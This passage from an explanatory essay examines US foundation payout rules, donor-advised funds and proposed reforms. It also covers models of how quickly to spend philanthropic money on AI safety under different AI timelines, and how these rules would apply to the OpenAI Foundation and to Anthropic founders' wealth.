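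Alexander Berger, who runs the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, replied to Reich that donor-advised funds pay out around 20% of their assets a year on average, far more than foundations. He thinks other tax breaks, such as the one for donating shares that have risen in value, do more to favour the rich. Reich answered that sponsors don't publish figures for each account, so the average can hide accounts that pay out nothing. He is right about that, as about 35% of accounts at community foundations and religious sponsors paid out less than 5% a year over a four-year period.

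A patient donor can instead reply that the delayed grant will be larger and that people in 2126 count too. But the taxpayers who cover the deduction in 2026 won't be alive to benefit. It is also hard to write a law that distinguishes a donor who is waiting for the right moment from one who has forgotten about the account.

The Accelerating Charitable Efforts (ACE) Act, which Senators Angus King and Chuck Grassley introduced in June 2021, would have given donors to donor-advised funds (DAFs) two options, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *The Bill Would Unnecessarily Divide DAFs Into Two Categories*. A donor could deduct her gift immediately and have 15 years to distribute it, or she could take up to 50 years but get no income tax deduction until the money left the account. Either way, the sponsor would owe a 50% tax on whatever remained at the deadline. Community foundations would have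 had easier terms, including an exemption from the 15-year limit for accounts under $1 million.

At 7%, $1 grows to $2.76 in 15 years, so the shorter option would have ruled out most of the gains from waiting. The longer one was less restrictive. A donor who invested her 65 cents of after-tax income for 30 years would have $4.95, and a full deduction at the end could bring the gift back up to $7.61. But she would have to live long enough to use the deduction, and nobody could save for centuries.

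The bill would also have stopped foundations from counting money put into these accounts toward their 5% payout, unless it reached a working charity by the end of the following year. Philanthropy Roundtable's *S. 1981 Imposes Ineffective and Counterproductive Limits on Private Foundations* objected that nobody had justified this change. Sponsors of the accounts complained about paperwork, community foundations resisted despite the concessions made to them, and most charity associations stayed quiet. The Act died in committee when that Congress ended (Williams 2023, *Policymakers are Paying Increasing Attention to Moving More Money Faster*).

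Effective altruists discussed the bill online in 2021 without agreeing on a response. One thought that few of the donors it would push to give sooner were saving for future generations, so any harm to patient philanthropy would be unintended. Some wanted to publicly defend the interests of future people. Others feared that this would make them look like apologists for tax avoidance, a reasonable worry given how few accounts belong to patient philanthropists. Another commenter expected patient donors to move their money into ordinary companies. Judging by the 30-year figures, that would be an expensive way to avoid the bill for anyone who lost the deduction.

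### Proposals since 2025

In 2025 the House passed a tax bill that would have raised the excise tax on the largest foundations' investment income from 1.39% to 10%, but the Senate dropped the increase. One supporter summed up the aim as "Deploy the money" (The Washington Times, 2025). But the increase probably would have reduced giving by foundations that pay out only the minimum, because they subtract this tax from their required payout. A foundation with $350 million of taxable investment income would have owed about $30 million more in tax, and its required payout to charity would have fallen by the same amount.

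Craig Kennedy, a former president of the Joyce Foundation, made a more direct proposal in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *A Bipartisan Plan to Raise the Foundation Payout Rate* (2025). He would raise the minimum to 6% or 7%, limit how much of a foundation's expenses count towards it, and require donor-advised funds to give as well. He hopes to win conservative votes by restricting foundations' political grants. At a 7% return, a foundation's dollar would grow to $1.19 over 30 years with a 6% payout and shrink to 86 cents with a 7% payout. If Congress raised the foundation rate without requiring donor-advised funds to give, patient donors would have a stronger reason to use those funds.

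Neither change looks likely soon. DeVaan and Collins blame the charity lobby, and report that Ken Kies, the Treasury's assistant secretary for tax policy, wants to spare donor-advised funds from burdensome regulation. Campaigners have turned to voluntary promises, such as the Level Up pledge, described by Candid, to pay out more than 5%. In 2026 a House committee approved several bills on charities, but the one on fiscal sponsorship, in which a charity houses other groups' projects, exempts foundations and donor-advised funds, according to Independent Sector's *House Committee Advances Nonprofit Bills in Partisan Markup* (2026). A bipartisan bill, the U.S. Senate's *IRA Charitable Rollover Facilitation and Enhancement Act of 2026* (2026), would make it easier to put money into donor-advised funds by letting people transfer it directly from retirement accounts tax-free. The law now allows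 such transfers only to other charities.

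## Does the rule matter for money meant for AI risk?

A donor who wants to reduce risks from advanced AI has a reason to spend sooner. Once AI becomes transformative, leftover money may be useless, either because humans have lost control or because the danger has passed. The yearly chance of reaching that point adds to the donor's discount rate. For a sole funder with n = 1, the best spending rate equals the discount rate. A 5% yearly chance of transformative AI, which implies a median wait of about 14 years, therefore makes the donor want to spend the 5% a year that the law requires. With a shorter timeline, the donor would want to spend more than 5% anyway, so the payout rule would not matter.

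| Median wait for transforming AI | Best yearly spending rate | Share of the fund the donor would give up to escape a 5% payout |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 13.9% | none |
| 10 years | 6.9% | none |
| 14 years | 5% | none |
| 24 years (2050) | 2.9% | 17% |
| 50 years | 1.4% | 73% |
| 100 years | 0.7% | 99% |

The table leaves out other risks. If the fund also has a 1% yearly chance of failing for some unrelated reason, the break-even median is 17 years.

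The table also uses the same chance of transforming AI for every year, but few forecasters believe the chance is constant. When it varies, a sole funder with n = 1 should spend one divided by the average number of years left. Suppose a donor sees a 60% chance that transforming AI arrives in 5 years and a 40% chance that it takes 60. Her median is 5 years but her average is 27, so she should spend only 3.7% a year. Despite her short median, the rule would make her spend more than she should, because she needs to save money in case transforming AI takes 60 years.

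Saved money might also stay useful after transformative AI arrives. ScienceMon (2025) asked in *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?* whether to give faster, and got conflicting advice. Caleb Maresca replied that if AI displaces most human labour, capital will matter more and billions of people may need help. Tristan Cook guessed that money won't be useful, because he thinks human disempowerment or extinction is the most likely outcome and even the good outcomes look strange. A donor who thinks these two views are equally likely should count only half the yearly chance of transformative AI. If the median time to transformative AI is 7 years, that cuts the discount rate from 9.9% to 5%, the legal minimum payout rate.

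### Models of AI safety spending

In *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* (2021), Michael Dickens, who writes about how to give effectively, built a simple model that treats all AI safety donors as one fund. Once a decade, the fund decides how much to spend on safety research and invests the rest. Nobody knows when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive or how much research will make it safe. If the fund hasn't paid for enough research by the time AGI arrives, everyone dies. If it has, humanity survives, and the model values the fund's remaining money at the logarithm of the amount.

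If the median estimate for AGI's arrival is a decade away, the optimal spending rate in the model is 5% a year for the first decade and 1–2% after that if AGI still hasn't appeared. With a median of 2050, spending peaks at 3% a year. With a median 100 years away, the fund spends nothing for 50 years and then about 1% a year. So the payout rule would force a foundation to spend faster than the model's optimum for all but the shortest timelines.

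These low rates depend on money keeping its value after AGI. In an earlier draft of the model, money left over after AGI was worth nothing, and the fund spent far more each decade, sometimes everything at once. The model also assumes that money can be turned into research instantly. One reader objected that AI safety has a greater shortage of people than of money, so Dickens tried the model with labour in place of capital. With a 20% return on building capacity and a median AGI date of 2050, everyone in that version worked on expanding the field until 2050, when some moved to research.

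That result makes the payout rule look less harmful. The law counts a grant to a training programme as spending, but in the model it is a kind of saving. A patient foundation can meet much of the 5% requirement with such grants, as long as the field can absorb the money.

A more detailed model from 2022 has a single funder who buys research and influence over AI developers. The funder cares only about the chance that AGI goes well, so leftover money has no value. If the median date for AGI was 2030 and safety was hard to achieve, the recommended spending averaged about 35% a year over the rest of the decade. Even in the slowest case, with a median of 2050, it was about 6.5%. Donors were actually spending an estimated 3% at most. On these results, the payout rule would have helped by pushing donors to spend more.

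Trammell thought the approach was largely right for someone who controls the whole AI safety budget. A donor who controls only part of it has to consider how other donors will respond, and Trammell's own work on that problem had led him to different conclusions. He also found errors that he thought were large enough to make the numbers unreliable. For instance, the relative value of spending before and after a final warning that AGI was close depended on the units in which the user entered money. One of the builders replied that this error shouldn't affect the main results, which assume no spending after the warning, but he had not yet worked through the other errors.

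In May 2026 Dickens returned to the question in *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*, with his own donor-advised fund in mind. He wants to give the same amount every year until AI makes his money irrelevant. If he knew that was five years away, he would give 20% of his starting money each year, and if he knew it was ten, 10%. If the two were equally likely, he would put half his money into each plan, giving 15% a year for the first five years and 5% a year for the next five. With a median estimate of seven years, he calculates that he should give about 20% in the first year.

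This method leans towards early giving. Dividing by the average wait gives 13.3% in the five-or-ten-year example and roughly 10% in the 7-year one, both well above the legal minimum. The increase from 5% in 2021 comes partly from the shorter timeline and partly from no longer counting the value of leftover money.

Dickens left out investment returns, which he expects to be about 5% a year. A commenter, Oscar D, thought 50–100% a year was reasonable for funds that bet on AI. He reasoned that AI and its supply chain make up about 3% of the world's capital and will grow to be most of it, a thirtyfold gain over a decade or so. That is about 41% a year, and today's shareholders would get it only if new companies and new share issues took little of the growth. Dickens answered that a few years of very high returns, if anything, suggest lower returns later.

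### Saving for the intelligence explosion

Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson, researchers at the think tank Forethought, are among the optimists. In the Forethought podcast episode *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* (online by July 2026), they suggest that a donor who takes transformative AI seriously could plausibly multiply her money 10 to 100 times. They would spend most of it during the intelligence explosion, when AI speeds up its own development and progress becomes extremely fast. AI workers could then fill jobs that charities now struggle to fill, and donors who adapt faster than big institutions could find "crazy philanthropic bargains".

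High returns alone don't justify waiting, since they lower a sole funder's best spending rate only if n is below 1. The case for waiting also depends on a dollar buying much more during the explosion than before it. MacAskill worries that it may not, because charities might need years of real-world learning that AI labour can't shorten. He and Davidson call their work early-stage, and they think the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors.

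*Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* (Carol N, 2026) is a reply written for Manifund, a charity funding platform. MacAskill had estimated in a draft that a large donor might want to give 5% of her current budget before the end of 2029. Carol N estimates 30–50%, mainly because other donors' money will grow too, as many future donors already hold shares in AI companies. A donor with $1 billion might provide half of this year's funding. If she waits until her money grows to $10 billion, she might provide 1% of that year's $1 trillion in funding. If her impact is proportional to her share of funding, the later year would have to be 50 times as important to justify waiting.

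The figures are only illustrative, but the argument is strong, and it fits Trammell's model of several funders. In that model, a patient funder saves because the others spend early. Here most of the others can't spend early, because their wealth is tied up in company shares, so the shortage of money comes in the next few years. In the Asterisk debate, Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving similarly said that donors with cash now should probably spend it faster, to fill the best funding gaps before the new money arrives.

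Carol N also argues that organisations take years to find out what works and to earn trust, so money given now creates places to give later. MacAskill agrees with much of this. He said that grants that let a donor give more, and more effectively, at the crucial time may often be the best use of money now. Carol N doubts that these differ much from ordinary grants. If that is right, the two sides are closer than they appear from their percentages. A foundation could not use some of the quick ways to spend, though. For example, Carol N expects $20 billion of spending on the 2026 election, but US charities are not allowed to fund campaigns.

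The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was harsher. A commenter quoted him as saying that by the time MacAskill wants to spend, people will be dead or will have lost, or they will be winning and have plenty of funding. Carol N replied that MacAskill worries less about extinction than about which future the survivors get. A donor who wants to shape that future may have more influence later, but one who mainly wants to prevent an AI catastrophe has little reason to save for a time when it may already have happened.

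### What the rule would cost over five years

A private foundation could not follow MacAskill's plan by simply holding its money. One created at the start of 2026 would owe three years of payouts by the end of 2029, or about 15% of its starting assets with no growth. If its assets grew at a rate of tenfold every five years, it would owe about 31% of the starting amount, which is within the range his critics recommend.

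Suppose a foundation with $10 billion would have $100 billion after five years if it gave nothing. If it pays out 5% at the end of each year, it has about $77 billion left and has granted about $10.6 billion. The final fund is $23 billion smaller, and to make up for that, the early grants need to do about twice as much good per dollar as the later ones would have done. The law is slightly less strict, because a new foundation can pay each year's amount a year late. If the foundation always did so, it would have about $90 billion and would have granted about $5.5 billion.

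Even if the money grew a hundredfold, the foundation would still have 77% of what it would have had without the rule. Even if people who expect an intelligence explosion soon are right that waiting is better, the rule costs them relatively little because they don't plan to wait long. They can also avoid most of that cost by granting the 5% to a donor-advised fund.

A donor who saves for years may change her values, so MacAskill and Davidson suggest that she could irrevocably hand the money to an independent foundation bound by a constitution. In the United States, the payout rule would normally apply to such a foundation.

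### Which AI fortunes the rule covers

In May 2026, Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees together had about $370 billion in philanthropic assets, as The Next Web reports. The largest part is the OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake in OpenAI, which Ransohoff (2026) valued at about $220 billion in *The third wave of American philanthropy*.

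Despite its name, the OpenAI Foundation is a public charity, so the payout rule doesn't apply to it. OpenAI (2025) told California's attorney general that its founders chose a public charity as the most effective way to pursue their mission. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 confirms this status. The main way to qualify is to get at least a third of total support from the public over five years. The return reports 86.75%, or $7.7 million of gifts out of $8.9 million, with the rest coming from investment income. The value of a charity's assets doesn't count in this test, so even a stake worth $220 billion makes no difference until it produces income.

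The return covers the year before OpenAI's restructuring of October 2025. The restructuring led some commentators to say that the nonprofit had become a private foundation. In *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?*, Aprill concludes that it still qualifies as a public charity. Berger suspects it will eventually become a private foundation.

That could happen through the support test. Gains from selling shares don't count as support, but interest and dividends do. The foundation has pledged $25 billion to curing diseases and to "AI resilience", a programme that OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba will lead, according to Fortune (2026). If it sold $25 billion of shares and kept the money in bonds yielding 4%, it would earn $1 billion a year in interest. Gifts of $7.7 million would then be less than 1% of its support. To keep its status, the foundation would need far more public donations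 or another legal basis.

If it were a private foundation with $220 billion, it would have to pay out nearly $11 billion a year. It granted $7.6 million in 2024 and has promised to give $1 billion by the end of 2026. The rule would therefore require far more than it has granted or promised, though a foundation short of cash could give away shares instead.

Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. The payout rule in section 4942 applies only to money in a private foundation, so the pledge alone doesn't trigger it. While their company is unlisted, founders also have a tax reason to choose a donor-advised fund over a private foundation. A donor who gives unlisted shares to a private foundation can usually deduct only what she paid for them, which for a founder may be almost nothing. If she gives them to a donor-advised fund, she can usually deduct their market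 value. Most of this difference disappears once the shares trade on an exchange.

Anthropic's employees have a generous donation-matching scheme. Rob Reich told Asterisk's audience that wealth advisers are selling these employees donor-advised funds as a place to leave money until they have a plan. He urged anyone who uses such a fund to commit to giving away 10% or 20% of it each year.

It is hard to predict how fast all these donors will spend. Berger considers 10% a year plausible, which would be $37 billion on Ransohoff's total. Reich points out that rich people have tended to give only 1% or 1.5% a year, and at 1.5% these donors would give about $5.6 billion. A 5% minimum on the whole amount would require about $18 billion, so it would raise giving a lot if Reich's figure is right but not at all if Berger's is. But most of the slow givers would probably be busy or undecided people who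 have no theory about the best time to give.

### The limit on business holdings

The 1969 Act also limits how much of a company a private foundation can own. Under section 4943 of the tax code, the foundation and its insiders, who include major donors and their families, may together hold up to 20% of a company's voting shares. The limit is 35% if unrelated people control the company. A foundation may hold 2% whatever its insiders own. It normally has five years to dispose of excess shares received as a gift, and the IRS can allow five more. After that it owes a yearly tax of 10% of the excess shares' value, and eventually 200% if it still holds them.

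The law adds the donor's shares to the foundation's, so a founder can't get under the limit by moving shares to her foundation. If she keeps 30% of the votes, her foundation can hold only 2%. Seven founders with separate foundations would generally each have their own limit, but if all seven funded the same foundation, the law would count their shares together. Congress extended the limit to donor-advised funds in 2006, so using one wouldn't avoid it.

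The OpenAI Foundation would have a serious problem if it became a private foundation, because its 26% stake is six percentage points over the limit. At Ransohoff's valuation, those six points are worth about $51 billion, almost five times the required annual payout. The excess could be much larger, because the law generally measures voting shares by their power to elect directors and, according to OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone*, the foundation controls the company.

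The foundation might argue that its stake is a program-related investment, which the limit doesn't cover. But an investment doesn't qualify if earning a return is a substantial aim. OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, has written that as the company succeeds, the stake will be worth more and pay for the nonprofit's charitable work, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026).

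A foundation forced to sell shares could reinvest the proceeds, even in other AI companies, so the sale would not make it give money away sooner. A forced sale could still hurt a donor more than the payout rule if she expects one company to grow a hundredfold, or if her plan for reducing AI risk depends on controlling that company. A donor in neither position may be wise to sell anyway. A coalition of more than 60 nonprofits is pressing the OpenAI Foundation to diversify, in case AI shares collapse before it has spent the money.
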